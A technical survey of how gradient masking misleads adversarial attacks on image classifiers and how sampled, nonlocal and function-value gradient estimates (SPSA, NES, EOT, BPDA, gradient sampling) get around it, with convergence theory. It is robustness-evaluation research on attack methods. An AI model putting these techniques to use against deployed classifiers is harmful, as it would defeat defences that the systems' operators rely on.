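# Sampled and nonlocal gradient estimates in adversarial attacks on image classifiers

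## Adversarial attacks and how gradients come to mislead them

An adversarial example is an image altered slightly so that a classifier, a program that sorts images into categories, misclassifies it. The alteration is usually too small for a person to notice. Researchers search for such images to measure how robust a classifier is. The search normally follows a gradient, which is a list of numbers (one per pixel value) giving the direction in which a small change raises the classifier's error fastest. Some classifiers have gradients that are zero, random or misleading. An attack that follows them fails, and the classifier looks robust whether or not it is. Sampled and nonlocal gradient estimates work around this problem by replacing the gradient at one image with one computed from many nearby images or from a stand-in function.

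*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) defines an adversarial example as an altered image x′ that is close to the original x under some measure of distance and that the classifier labels incorrectly. The usual measure is the largest change to any single pixel value, and the perturbation budget, ε, limits this change. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, ε is commonly 8/255, so each colour value, on its scale from 0 to 255, may change by up to 8.

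Small perturbations can fool a classifier mostly because their effects add up across many pixel values. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) illustrates this with a linear model, which multiplies each of n pixel values by a weight and adds up the results. If every pixel value moves by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the total rises by εmn, where m is the average absolute value of the weights. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so a budget of ε = 8/255 raises the total by about 96m. Random noise of the same size changes the total far less because its contributions mostly cancel. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks behave linearly enough to have the same weakness.

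### One step and many steps

Attacks work on the loss, L(θ, x, y), a number that is large when a model with weights θ gives the correct label y a low probability for image x. Training lowers the loss by changing the weights. An attack leaves the weights alone and raises the loss by changing the image. The gradient it needs, ∇ₓL, comes from backpropagation, which works backwards through the network's layers. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues uses it once:

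x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

The sign function keeps only a direction, up or down, for each pixel value, and multiplying by ε makes every change as large as the budget allows. If the loss were linear within the budget, no other attack within it could raise the loss more. GoogLeNet, an image classifier of the time, changed its prediction at ε = 0.007, the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record.

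Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes smaller steps and computes a new gradient after each:

xₜ₊₁ = Π[ xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)) ]

The step size α is normally smaller than ε. The projection Π returns any pixel value outside the budget to the nearest allowed value. PGD usually starts from a random point inside the budget, and an attacker can restart it many times and keep the best result. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, ran it from 100,000 random starting points around individual test images. The runs ended at many different local maxima of the loss, far apart but almost equally high. Mądry and colleagues conjectured from this that an attacker who uses only gradients will not find much better points than PGD does, though they allowed that isolated higher maxima might exist. The conjecture depends on gradients leading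 uphill over more than a tiny distance, which they fail to do in the cases below.

### What the attacker knows, and what a score means

Both formulas require the model's weights. An attack is white-box if the attacker has the weights and full details of any defence. Athalye and colleagues assume that such an attacker knows everything except the outcomes of the classifier's random choices at test time.

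A black-box attacker sees only the model's outputs. If the model returns a probability for each class, the attacker can estimate the gradient by changing the image slightly and measuring how the probabilities change. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues noted in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) that this method does not apply to a service that returns only the predicted label. Nearly all small changes to an image leave its label the same, so the attacker rarely has a difference to measure. The Boundary Attack, one of several that Boenisch, Sperl and Böttinger ran against their models in *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (2021), needs only labels. It starts from an image that the model already misclassifies and walks at random along the border between right and wrong answers, moving closer to the original image. In a transfer attack, the attacker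 computes the altered image on another model and tries it on the target, which often makes the same mistake.

Researchers report the outcome of an attack as robust accuracy, the share of test images that the model still classifies correctly. This is an upper bound on the model's accuracy under the best possible attack. If adversarial examples exist within the budget for 60 of 100 images and an attack finds them for only 25, the reported robust accuracy is 75%, but the best possible attack would reduce it to 40%. A high robust accuracy may therefore come from a strong model or from a weak attack. Athalye and colleagues note that one successful attack is enough to break a defence, whereas a defender has to show that no attack can succeed.

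*Measuring the False Sense of Security* (Gomes, 2022) reports results for several attacks on the same CIFAR-10 models at ε = 8/255. SPSA is a black-box attack that estimates gradients from scores, and AutoAttack is a standard set of white-box and black-box attacks. The figures are percentages of images classified correctly.

| Model | No attack | FGSM | PGD | SPSA | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
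| Trained on PGD examples | 66.0 | 35.0 | 29.5 | 39.0 | 27.5 |
| Trained on FGSM examples, after a collapse | 78.0 | 73.0 | 0.0 | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| Trained with gradient clipping | 93.0 | 54.0 | 11.5 | 41.0 | 0.0 |
| Adversarial Interpolation, a published defence | 91.5 | 76.0 | 73.5 | 73.0 | 39.0 |

The attacks roughly agree for the model in the top row. For Adversarial Interpolation, PGD and SPSA agree to within half a point, but both overstate the robustness by more than 30 points. Agreement between two attacks, even of quite different kinds, is therefore rather weak evidence that either estimate is close to the true robustness.

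### The first accounts of gradient masking

Gradient masking occurs when adversarial examples exist near an image but the model's gradients do not lead to them. The best-known early case is defensive distillation, which Papernot and colleagues proposed in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (2015). They reported that it cut an attack's success rate from 95.89% to 0.45% on one network and from 87.89% to 5.11% on another.

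Defensive distillation changes the softmax, the last layer of a classifier, which turns raw class scores (logits) z into probabilities. With a temperature T, the probability of class i is exp(zᵢ/T) divided by the sum of exp(zⱼ/T) over all classes. The defender trains a network at a high temperature, such as 100, and uses its output probabilities as labels to train a second network of the same size at the same temperature. The defender then runs the second network at temperature 1. During training, the logits grow about T times larger to offset the division by T. In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) found that the sum of the logits' absolute values averaged 5.8 in an ordinary network and 482 in a distilled one.

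At temperature 1 these large logits saturate the softmax. A gap of 5 between the top two logits leaves the runner-up a probability of about 0.7%. A gap of 500 leaves it e⁻⁵⁰⁰, which is far too small for 32-bit arithmetic to represent, so the computer rounds both the probability and the gradient to zero. Carlini and Wagner divided the logits by T before the softmax, which restored the gradients, and made two smaller changes to the original attack. The modified attack reached its chosen wrong label on 96.4% of images while changing 4.7% of the pixels. It succeeded 86% of the time against an undistilled network, so distillation had given no added protection. They later broke distilled networks with 100% success under three measures of distance in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016). Dividing the logits by T did not make FGSM work, and Carlini and Wagner wrote that they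 could not explain why.

The name "gradient masking" comes from *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016), in which Papernot and colleagues attacked models without using their gradients. The attacker collects a small set of images, queries the target model for their labels, and trains a substitute network on those labels. The attacker then creates new images where the substitute's output changes most, labels them with the target, and retrains the substitute. After a few rounds, the attacker runs FGSM on the substitute and submits the resulting images to the target. FGSM failed when computed directly on a distilled network, but it worked through a substitute at every distillation temperature Papernot and colleagues tried.

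They repeated the comparison on models trained with FGSM examples of handwritten digits. A model trained at ε = 0.15 misclassified 10.12% of examples computed on itself at ε = 0.3, and 38.54% of those computed on the substitute. A model trained at ε = 0.3 misclassified about 1% of each. The second model seems to have gained some real resistance to these attacks, while part of the first model's apparent resistance came from gradients that were unhelpful to the attacker. Papernot and colleagues make the general point in *Towards the Science of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2016) that a defence that disturbs the search for adversarial examples without correcting the wrong predictions remains open to transfer.

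### Adversarial training and its collapse

Training on attacked images, as in that comparison, is called adversarial training. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as a problem with two levels:

minimise over θ the average of [ max over allowed δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner part is an attack, which searches for the change δ within the budget that raises the loss most. The outer part adjusts the weights so that even this worst case has a low loss. Goodfellow and colleagues had already trained a digit classifier on an equal mix of clean and FGSM images, which cut its error on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry and colleagues used PGD for the inner part and reported robust accuracy of 89% on the digit set MNIST and 46% on CIFAR-10. Athalye and colleagues later attacked the CIFAR-10 model with their own methods, did not refute the claim, and judged that this form of training does not obscure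 gradients.

Adversarial training with PGD takes a lot of computation because each training batch needs a whole PGD attack. A one-step attack takes much less, but Tramèr and colleagues pointed out that a network can reach a low loss on one-step examples in two ways. It can become robust, so that no allowed change to an image raises the loss much. Or its loss surface can curve near each image so that a single gradient step barely raises the loss, while other allowed changes still raise it a lot. They called the second outcome a degenerate minimum and showed that an existing model had reached one.

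The model was an Inception v3 network that Kurakin and colleagues had trained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, using a one-step attack that steers towards the least likely class. This attack reached 19% of the loss that a many-step attack could find on an ordinary Inception v3, but only 7% on the adversarially trained one. The adversarially trained network's gradients were larger than the ordinary network's (an average norm of 0.17 against 0.10), whereas gradients vanish under distillation, but they pointed in the wrong direction.

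Tramèr and colleagues then compared attacks on the trained model at a budget of 16/256. The one-step attack gave an error rate of 26.6%, while examples computed on an undefended network, Inception v4, gave 36.3% without any knowledge of the target. When they used half the budget on a random step and then took a gradient step from the new position, the error rate rose to 64.8%. Two successive gradient steps gave 58.3%, so close to the image, a random direction served the attacker better than the gradient.

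Researchers now call this failure catastrophic overfitting, because it tends to happen suddenly in training that had been going well. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, trained a CIFAR-10 network on FGSM examples and tested it with ten-step PGD. Robust accuracy fell from 45% to 0.5% within one pass through the training data. Pan then retrained with more frequent checkpoints and found that the fall took about 75 batches. In a 100-batch window around the collapse, accuracy on clean images rose from 73% to 80%, while the cosine between the FGSM and PGD directions, which is 1 when they coincide, dropped from 0.82 to 0.00.

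A weak test can miss all of this. Measured robust accuracy climbed to 86% under three-step PGD with steps of 2/255, while ten-step PGD broke the model. Three such steps can move a pixel value by at most 6/255 from its starting point, so accuracy should be somewhat higher than under the longer attack, but this limit hardly explains why measured accuracy climbed as the model got weaker.

The collapse reflects a bump in the loss between the clean image and the point where FGSM lands. *SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) varied the length of the FGSM step on a collapsed model trained at ε = 8/255. Accuracy dropped sharply for a step of 2/255 but stayed high for a step of 6/255 in the same direction. Because FGSM training always takes the full step, it lowers the loss at the clean image and around the landing point without checking the loss between them. PGD takes shorter steps and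 lands on the bump. Gomes plotted the loss along the gradient direction for masked networks and found the same shape, a steep rise close to the image followed by a rapid fall. One of Gomes's models, trained on FGSM examples at 16/255, correctly classified 71.0% of clean images, 88.5% of images under the FGSM attack it had trained on, and none under PGD.

The distortion starts before the accuracy falls. *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training* (2020) reported that FGSM and PGD reach similar losses early in one-step training but very different ones once gradient masking begins. According to the thesis *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), even before the collapse, the attack step lowers the loss on a few training examples when it should raise it. Pan saw the two attack directions diverge over 200 to 300 batches before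 robustness collapsed.

Researchers agree less about the cause. Teymourian and colleagues blame a fixed, fairly large step size, and they prevent the collapse by varying it. On PathMNIST, a set of medical images, their method kept 35.54% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 0.42% for plain FGSM training. Pan attributes the collapse to the weights drifting in directions that barely alter the training loss. Along the path from a running average of the weights to the collapsed weights, that loss varied by at most 7.5%, while robust accuracy fell by 69% to 77%. Resetting the weights to their running average stopped the collapse in a modified training method, but not in plain FGSM training. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) likens the failure to a backdoor, with the FGSM pattern acting as the trigger. These accounts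 may well be compatible, and an evaluator can detect this kind of masking with ordinary many-step PGD whichever account is right. The masking caused by distillation was harder to detect because it disabled many-step attacks too.

### Gradients that a defence obscures by design

In one-step training, the network learns the masking. Athalye and colleagues used the term "obfuscated gradients" only for masking that necessarily follows from the defence's design, and they found three types.

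Shattered gradients are nonexistent or incorrect because the defence contains an operation that is numerically unstable or has no useful derivative. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel value to the nearest tenth before classification, so that 0.52 and 0.53 both become 0.5. The derivative of rounding is zero everywhere except at the jumps, where it does not exist, so backpropagation returns zero for every pixel. Yet moving a pixel value from 0.54 to 0.56 changes the rounded value from 0.5 to 0.6, and so changes the classifier's input.

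Stochastic gradients come from randomness at test time. For example, a defence might resize each image by a random amount and pad it at a random position. An attacker who computes the gradient for one amount and position gets a direction suited to those values, but the defence will pick new ones when it processes the finished image.

Vanishing or exploding gradients, which are useless for choosing a step, arise when a defence runs a long chain of computation, such as a loop that cleans the image over many passes. Over 50 passes, the gradient shrinks by a factor of about 10¹⁵ if each pass halves it, and grows by a factor of more than 600 million if each pass multiplies it by 1.5.

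Gradient masking can also arise unintentionally. Boenisch and colleagues studied differentially private training, which clips gradients and adds noise to them to protect the people in the training data. With heavy noise and a high clipping limit, the success rate of PGD against one of their digit classifiers levelled off after about ten steps and never reached 100%, even at a budget of 0.3. Earlier researchers had interpreted similar plateaus as a gain in robustness. Gradients that look sensible can also be misleading. In *Gradient Masking All-at-Once*, Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues (2024) examined a defence whose gradients produced changes that looked like the target class to people, which many would take as a good sign, and showed that the defence was not robust.

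### Two ways around a bad gradient

One repair is to estimate the gradient from the model's outputs alone, without backpropagation. The attacker picks a random direction, evaluates the model at points on either side of the image, and uses the difference in outputs to estimate the slope in that direction. Averaging over many directions gives an estimate of the gradient. SPSA chooses each direction by giving every pixel a random sign, while natural evolution strategies (NES) use Gaussian noise. The method works even if the model contains operations without a derivative, but it needs the outputs to differ between the two points. A distilled network whose probabilities round to exactly 0 and 1 returns the same values on both sides of the image, so an attacker who sees only those probabilities learns no more from the differences than from the gradient.

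The other repair still uses backpropagation but changes the points at which the attacker applies it or the function it passes through. A nonlocal gradient is the average of gradients at many points scattered around the image, over a distance called the smoothing width (σ). Bumps much narrower than σ have little influence on its direction. The random first step of Tramèr and colleagues is close to a one-sample version of this. Against a randomised defence, the attacker averages gradients over the defence's own random draws (expectation over transformation, or EOT). Averaging does not help against the rounding defence, because the gradient is zero at practically every point. The attacker can instead substitute a smooth function for the rounding step in the backward pass (backward pass differentiable approximation, or BPDA), or compare outputs at points far enough apart to cross a jump.

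## Theory: what a sampled gradient measures, and what it costs

Function-value estimates and nonlocal gradients look like different tools, but both estimate the slope of a blurred copy of the loss. Let f(x) be the number that an attacker wants to raise, such as the loss at image x. Let d be the number of pixel values, and let u be a list of d independent draws from the standard normal distribution, one per pixel value. The smoothed loss is

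f_σ(x) = E[ f(x + σu) ]

where E denotes the average over all draws of u. A larger smoothing width σ blurs more. (BPDA falls outside this theory.)

### Two formulas for one slope

An attacker can obtain the gradient of f_σ without differentiating f. Write y = x + σu for the noisy image. The smoothed loss is then the integral of f(y) times a Gaussian density centred on x. Moving x shifts the density but leaves f(y) as it was, so only the density needs a derivative. That derivative is the density times (y − x)/σ², which equals u/σ, so

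∇f_σ(x) = E[ f(x + σu) u ] / σ

In practice, the attacker adds noise to the image, reads off the loss, and gives the most weight to the noise patterns that came with a high loss. Raw losses make this very noisy. A loss of 2 at σ = 0.01 contributes terms of size 200 or so, which cancel only over a great many draws. Because u averages to zero, the attacker can subtract f(x) from each value without changing the average. Because u and −u are equally likely, the attacker can also subtract the value on the opposite side of the image:

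∇f_σ(x) = E[ (f(x + σu) − f(x − σu)) u ] / (2σ)

*Random gradient-free minimization of convex functions* (Nesterov, 2011) bases its analysis on such differences because they stay bounded as σ shrinks. Lecture slides from the University of Waterloo derive the same identity for other kinds of noise and state that Gaussian noise requires f to be defined everywhere. Pixel values lie between 0 and 1, so an attacker must either clip the noisy images or give the model values outside its normal range.

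The other formula moves the derivative inside the average:

∇f_σ(x) = E[ ∇f(x + σu) ]

The right-hand side is the nonlocal gradient. This step is valid if f has no jumps and is locally Lipschitz, which means that near any point f changes by at most a constant times the distance moved. f may have kinks, because a random point lands on one with probability zero. Suh, Simchowitz and colleagues (2022), in *Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?*, proved versions of both results for robot simulators. Their proof for averaged gradients requires f to be continuous, but the function-value formula holds even when f has jumps. An ordinary image classifier is continuous, so the two formulas agree on average and differ only in how noisy they are.

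### Ripples and steps

The function f(x) = x + 0.05 sin(100x) is a rising line with small ripples. Its slope, 1 + 5 cos(100x), is negative at about 44% of points. At those points, an attacker who follows the local slope heads the wrong way, although f rises over any distance much longer than a ripple.

Gaussian smoothing multiplies the ripple by exp(−(100σ)²/2). At σ = 0.03 this factor is 0.011, so the smoothed slope is 1 + 0.056 cos(100x) and stays between about 0.94 and 1.06. The smoothed slope is positive everywhere once σ exceeds about 0.018, a little over a quarter of the ripple's 0.063 wavelength.

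An attacker has to approximate these exact averages with a finite sample. At σ = 0.03, the gradient at a single noisy point has a standard deviation of 3.5 around a mean of about 1. The average of 25 such gradients has the wrong sign about 8% of the time, and the average of 100 about 0.2%. A single two-sided difference has a standard deviation of only 1.4 to 2.0, depending on x. In one dimension, function values therefore give a less noisy estimate than gradients do, but this advantage disappears for images, which have thousands of dimensions.

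If f rounds x to the nearest tenth, like the rounding defence described earlier, its graph is a staircase with an average slope of 1. Averaging sampled gradients still gives zero, whatever the sampling width or number of samples.

Differences of outputs can recover the staircase's overall slope of 1. The simplest is [f(x + h) − f(x − h)]/(2h). At h = 0.02, the result is zero at the 60% of points where both samples lie on the same step, and 2.5 at the rest. At h = 0.23, the samples are 0.46 apart with four or five jumps between them, so the result is 0.87 or 1.09. Once the samples are more than a step apart, the difference always has the right sign, and its error is at most 0.1/(2h). Random differences also recover the slope. At σ = 0.05, half the width of a step, the slope of the smoothed staircase is within 1.5% of 1 everywhere.

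Suh and colleagues point out that the averaged gradients have exactly zero sample variance in a case like this. An attacker who checks whether the samples agree will find that they agree perfectly, even though their average is wrong.

Replacing a jump with a steep ramp makes f continuous, and both formulas are then correct on average, but the practical problem remains. Suppose a ramp of height 1 is 0.001σ wide and the attacker's image lies at its centre. A noisy copy of the image has a 0.04% chance of landing on the ramp, so 100 copies all miss it 96% of the time, and their average gradient is then zero. A copy that hits the ramp contributes 1000/σ, which keeps the long-run average correct. Suh and colleagues call this "empirical bias". In this example the variance of one sampled gradient is about 400/σ², against about 0.09/σ² for one two-sided difference. An attacker who replaces a rounding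 step with a smooth curve has the same problem if the curve follows the step too closely.

Onoda, Parmas and colleagues (2026), in *Does "Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?" Give Better Policy Gradients?*, proposed a test for this failure. It compares how much the function values vary across the noisy points with how much the gradients vary. With their usual setting, and leaving out a small allowance for sampling error, it trusts the gradients only if

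variance of gradients ≥ 1.4 × (variance of f)/σ² − 2 × |average gradient|²

For a straight line of slope 1, the variance of f is σ² and the right-hand side is −0.6, so the line passes. For the staircase at a large width, the average gradient is zero and the right-hand side is about 1.4, but the gradients do not vary, so the staircase fails. Nothing in the test is specific to robotics, so an evaluator could apply it to a defence suspected of shattering gradients. On standard robot-control tasks, however, Onoda and colleagues got strong results without a test for jumps, by weighting the two estimates according to their variance. They concluded that empirical bias hardly mattered on those tasks. The bias seems likely to matter more against a defence that contains a rounding step.

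### Estimates from function values

Attackers use three main versions of the two-sided difference. In the table, eᵢ is a change of 1 in pixel value i alone, v is a list of d random signs (+1 or −1), and u is Gaussian as before.

| Estimator | Formula | Model evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinate-wise | gᵢ = [f(x + σeᵢ) − f(x − σeᵢ)] / (2σ), for each i | 2d |
| SPSA | average over n draws of [f(x + σv) − f(x − σv)] v / (2σ) | 2n |
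| NES | average over n draws of [f(x + σu) − f(x − σu)] u / (2σ) | 2n |

NES samples the Gaussian formula directly, so its average is exactly ∇f_σ. The general form of SPSA divides by each component of the random direction instead of multiplying by it, which makes no difference when every component is +1 or −1. If the components were Gaussian, some would fall close to zero and make the quotient very large. For pixel value i, SPSA averages the coordinate-wise difference over cases in which every other pixel value has also moved up or down by σ. It therefore blurs the loss across all pixels, whereas the coordinate-wise estimate measures f only along d short lines through the image.

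Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, turned SPSA into an attack that broke several published defences. The attack runs a loop like PGD's but replaces the gradient with an average of estimates from a batch of sign directions. It minimises the correct class's logit minus the highest other logit, which becomes negative once the model misclassifies the image. Uesato and colleagues stress that gradient-free methods such as SPSA measure the result of finite changes, while backpropagation describes an infinitesimally small region. They cite a proof that SPSA can reach a global optimum under certain conditions, but note that their attack does not meet these conditions exactly. They regard the choice among gradient-free methods as relatively unimportant.

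### Noise and the price of dimension

Suppose the loss is linear near x, with gradient g. A single sign direction v then gives the estimate (v·g)v. Its average is g, because the product of two different random signs averages to zero. Its squared length is d(v·g)², which averages d|g|². Averaging over n independent directions leaves the mean at g and brings the mean squared length down to |g|²(1 + (d − 1)/n). The cosine between the estimate and the true gradient is therefore about

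1 / √(1 + (d − 1)/n)

CIFAR-10 images have d = 3,072, and ImageNet images at the usual size of 224 by 224 pixels have d = 150,528.

| Random directions (n) | Model evaluations | Cosine, CIFAR-10 | Cosine, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 256 | 0.20 | 0.03 |
| 1,024 | 2,048 | 0.50 | 0.08 |
| 8,192 | 16,384 | 0.85 | 0.23 |
| 65,536 | 131,072 | 0.98 | 0.55 |

Gaussian directions give almost the same figures, with d + 1 in place of d − 1. Schwinn, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) ran SPSA for 100 steps with a sample size of 8,192 in *Dynamically Sampled Nonlocal Gradients for Stronger Adversarial Attacks*. If each sample is a separate direction, this takes about 1.6 million evaluations per image. According to Nesterov, backpropagation takes at most four times as much computation as evaluating the function, so one step of this SPSA attack takes at least 4,000 times as much computation as one exact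 gradient.

An attack can still be useful when the cosine between the estimated and exact gradients is low. Suppose all components of the gradient are equally large and the attacker uses only the signs of the estimate, as PGD does with the exact gradient. With 8,192 directions, about 95% of the signs are correct on CIFAR-10 and 59% on ImageNet. The wrong signs cancel some of the gain from the right ones, so a step raises the loss by about 90% as much as a step with the exact gradient on CIFAR-10, and about 18% as much on ImageNet. An ImageNet attack can still make progress if it takes many more steps.

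For a linear loss, random directions are less efficient than the coordinate-wise method. The coordinate-wise method recovers the whole CIFAR-10 gradient from 6,144 evaluations, while 8,192 random directions need 16,384 evaluations and reach a cosine of 0.85 with the true gradient. But changing all pixels at once smooths the loss, which helps when the local gradient is misleading. It also changes the output more, typically by about √d times as much as changing one pixel value, or 55 times on CIFAR-10. This larger change may survive rounding in the model's reported scores when the effect of a single pixel would be lost.

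The factor d applies to whole searches as well as single estimates. Nesterov proved that random methods usually need at most about d times as many iterations as ordinary gradient methods to minimise a convex function (one shaped like a bowl). On a smooth test function they needed about 4d times as many, which Nesterov attributed to a cautious step size. Nesterov advised using these methods only if writing code for the gradient is impossible or takes too much work. Gradient masking is another reason to use them, because the attacker can compute the gradient easily but it doesn't help.

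The dependence on d may be weaker in practice. *Understanding Clipping in Zeroth-Order Optimization* (Gollapudi, Bertino and Oh, 2026) describes adversarial attacks as the first practical breakthrough for function-value methods. An early attack changed the inputs of the image classifier Inception v3, which have 268,203 dimensions. The paper also cites a proof that the number of steps can depend on the effective rank of the loss's curvature, roughly the number of directions in which the loss bends appreciably, instead of on d. Intuitively, errors in flat directions have little effect on the loss. The paper's evidence that this rank is low comes from fine-tuning language models and may not carry over to attacks on images.

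Averaging gradients avoids the factor d because each backpropagation returns all d components. Let V be the variance of the gradient across noisy copies of the image, summed over all components, and let G be the length of its mean. The average of N sampled gradients then has a cosine of about 1/√(1 + V/(NG²)) with the nonlocal gradient. If √V is five times G, 25 gradients give a cosine of 0.71 and 100 give 0.89, whatever the size of the image. An attacker with access to the weights therefore has good reason to average gradients when the loss is continuous.

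### Gradient sampling

Optimisation researchers combined gradients from nearby points long before anyone used the idea to attack classifiers. In 2005, Burke, Lewis and Overton published the gradient sampling algorithm, with its first convergence proof, to minimise functions with sharp creases. On these functions, steepest descent tends to bounce from side to side and can stall at a point that is not a minimum.

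*Gradient Sampling Methods for Nonsmooth Optimization* (Burke, Curtis and colleagues, 2018) sets out the algorithm. The algorithm samples at least d + 1 random points from a small ball around the current point and computes a gradient at each. It then finds the shortest weighted average of these gradients, with non-negative weights that sum to 1. If this vector is long enough, it steps in the opposite direction, choosing a step length that lowers the function. Otherwise, it shrinks the ball and tries again.

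The shortest weighted average of the sampled gradients can differ from their plain average. Take the function |x₁| + 0.1x₂, a valley that slopes gently along its length. Its gradient is (1, 0.1) where x₁ > 0 and (−1, 0.1) where x₁ < 0. If seven of ten sampled points have x₁ > 0, the plain average is (0.4, 0.1), which still points mostly across the valley. The shortest weighted average is (0, 0.1), which points exactly along it. An attacker who wants to raise the loss faces the same problem on a ridge.

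The convergence theorem covers locally Lipschitz functions whose gradients are continuous almost everywhere. With probability one, either the function value decreases without bound or the search approaches stationary points, where zero is a weighted average of the limits of nearby gradients. The 2005 proof relied on a stronger assumption than it stated, and according to Burke and colleagues nobody noticed for 12 years. The theorem holds with the corrected assumption.

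The main obstacle for attacks is the amount of computation. Each step needs at least 3,073 gradients for a CIFAR-10 image and 150,529 for an ImageNet image, and then solves a quadratic optimisation problem to find the shortest average of these gradients. Later variants keep the guarantees while sampling a constant number of gradients per step, partly by reusing old gradients from points still inside the ball.

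Schwinn and colleagues were inspired by gradient sampling but judged the search for the shortest average infeasible in high dimensions, so their attack, DSNGD, uses a weighted average of stored gradients instead. As the number of samples N grows, a plain average of gradients at noisy copies of the image converges to the nonlocal gradient, with an error proportional to 1/√N. They also describe following the nonlocal gradient as ordinary gradient ascent on the loss surface convolved with the noise distribution, which is f_σ. Averaging loses gradient sampling's special behaviour at creases, and the convergence theorem for gradient sampling does not cover it.

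### Convergence guarantees

For smooth functions, theorists measure success by the length of the gradient at the final point. This measure fails for functions with creases, because the gradient can have length 1 on both sides of a minimum, as it does for |x|. Even getting near a point with a small generalised gradient can take a number of steps that grows exponentially with d. Researchers therefore use a weaker condition, Goldstein stationarity. A point is (r, τ)-Goldstein stationary if some weighted average of the gradients within distance r of it has length at most τ.

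Kornowski (2026), in *The Complexity of Finding Stationary Points in Nonsmooth Nonconvex Optimization*, explains why this target can be reached. If the point is not yet stationary, combining about 1/τ² nearby gradients yields a direction that lowers the function by about rτ. A function that can fall only a limited amount allows about 1/(rτ) such improvements, so the total is about 1/(rτ³) gradients, whatever the value of d. Methods that achieve this rate have existed since 2020. Kornowski proved that no better rate is possible for a broad class of methods, including randomised ones, that move only in coordinates where some earlier gradient was non-zero. Halving τ therefore multiplies the worst-case number of gradients by eight.

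Noise in the gradients does not worsen this rate, so with a jagged loss, an attacker who has only noisy gradients is no worse off in this worst-case sense. For smooth functions, noise raises the optimal number of gradients from about 1/τ² to 1/τ⁴.

The factor d appears again when attackers have only function values. Nesterov's 2011 report gave, to his knowledge, the first bound for functions that are neither smooth nor convex. It grew roughly as d³ and concerned the gradient of the smoothed function. *Dimension-Free Decentralized Nonsmooth Nonconvex Stochastic Optimization* (2026) traces the later progress towards Goldstein's target, which began in 2022 with a bound proportional to d^(3/2)/(rτ⁴). *An Algorithm with Optimal Dimension-Dependence for Zero-Order Nonsmooth Nonconvex Stochastic Optimization* (Kornowski and Shamir, 2023) reduced this to d/(rτ³), which is d times the number of gradients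 a gradient method needs, and disproved a conjecture that d^(3/2) was the best possible.

These results depend on randomness. Ding and Yuan (2026), in *Exponential Deterministic Query Complexity of Goldstein Stationarity*, showed that methods that make no random choices need a number of queries that grows exponentially with d in the worst case, even if each query reveals everything about the function in some tiny neighbourhood. For a function with slope at most 1 that can fall by at most 1, reaching r = 1/2 and τ = 1/8 takes at least 3.5^((d−2)/2) queries, which is more than 10⁸³⁵ with the dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image. The hard function depends on the method it defeats, so the theorem has little bearing on any particular classifier. It does show that the coordinate-wise method cannot have a comparable guarantee, because that method makes no random choices.

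These theorems probably give an evaluator little assurance, because a stationary point need not be an adversarial example. A clean image may lie on a flat plateau, such as a saturated softmax produces. If r is smaller than the plateau, the image is already stationary, and a method may stop there without violating any guarantee. The theorems also assume a Lipschitz function, which excludes the staircase, and in their basic form they do not account for the perturbation budget.

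*Zeroth-Order Nonconvex Nonsmooth Optimization with Heavy-Tailed Noise* (2026) recounts that, for a smooth function, the gradient at the final point itself has a length of at most τ + Hr, where H limits how fast the gradient changes. The rippled line has H = 500, which at r = 0.03 allows a gradient of length 15, so an attacker learns nothing about the local slope from this bound. *A Gaussian smoothing-based zeroth-order method for Goldstein second-order stationarity* (2026) adds a condition on curvature and requires the gradient to change at a bounded rate. The curvature condition could help a search avoid settling at a point where the loss still rises in some direction.

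### Choosing the width

If the smoothing width is too small, the gradient stays masked. With σ = 0.003, a tenth of the earlier value, smoothing removes less than 5% of the ripple's height, and the slope still has the wrong sign at 43% of points. More samples do not help, because they only bring the estimate closer to this smoothed slope.

Too large a smoothing width σ erases the slope the attacker wants. Gaussian smoothing multiplies the height of a wave of length λ by exp(−2π²σ²/λ²), so a wave of length 2σ keeps 0.7% of its height, one of 4σ keeps 29%, and one of 10σ keeps 82%. A good width therefore exists only if the masking ripples are several times shorter than the useful structure. If their lengths are similar, every width either keeps both or removes both. In experiments by Schwinn and colleagues, large widths weakened the attack and very small ones made little difference. Their attack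 adjusts σ separately for each image as it runs.

In high dimensions, unlike in the one-dimensional examples, noise can move an image far while barely moving it along the attack's direction. Independent noise of width σ moves a CIFAR-10 image a total distance of about 55σ, but only about σ along any direction chosen in advance. An attack that changes every pixel value by 8/255 moves the image 1.74 along one direction, while noise with σ = 8/255 moves it about 0.03 along that direction. The noise therefore smooths out ripples in the loss that are very short compared with the attack's path. It cannot flatten a broad hump along the path if the hump keeps the same shape when the image moves in other directions. If the hump is confined to a small region around the image, however, noise in those other directions moves the noisy copies outside it. A random first step succeeded against one-step adversarial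 training, which suggests that the masking there was local in this sense.

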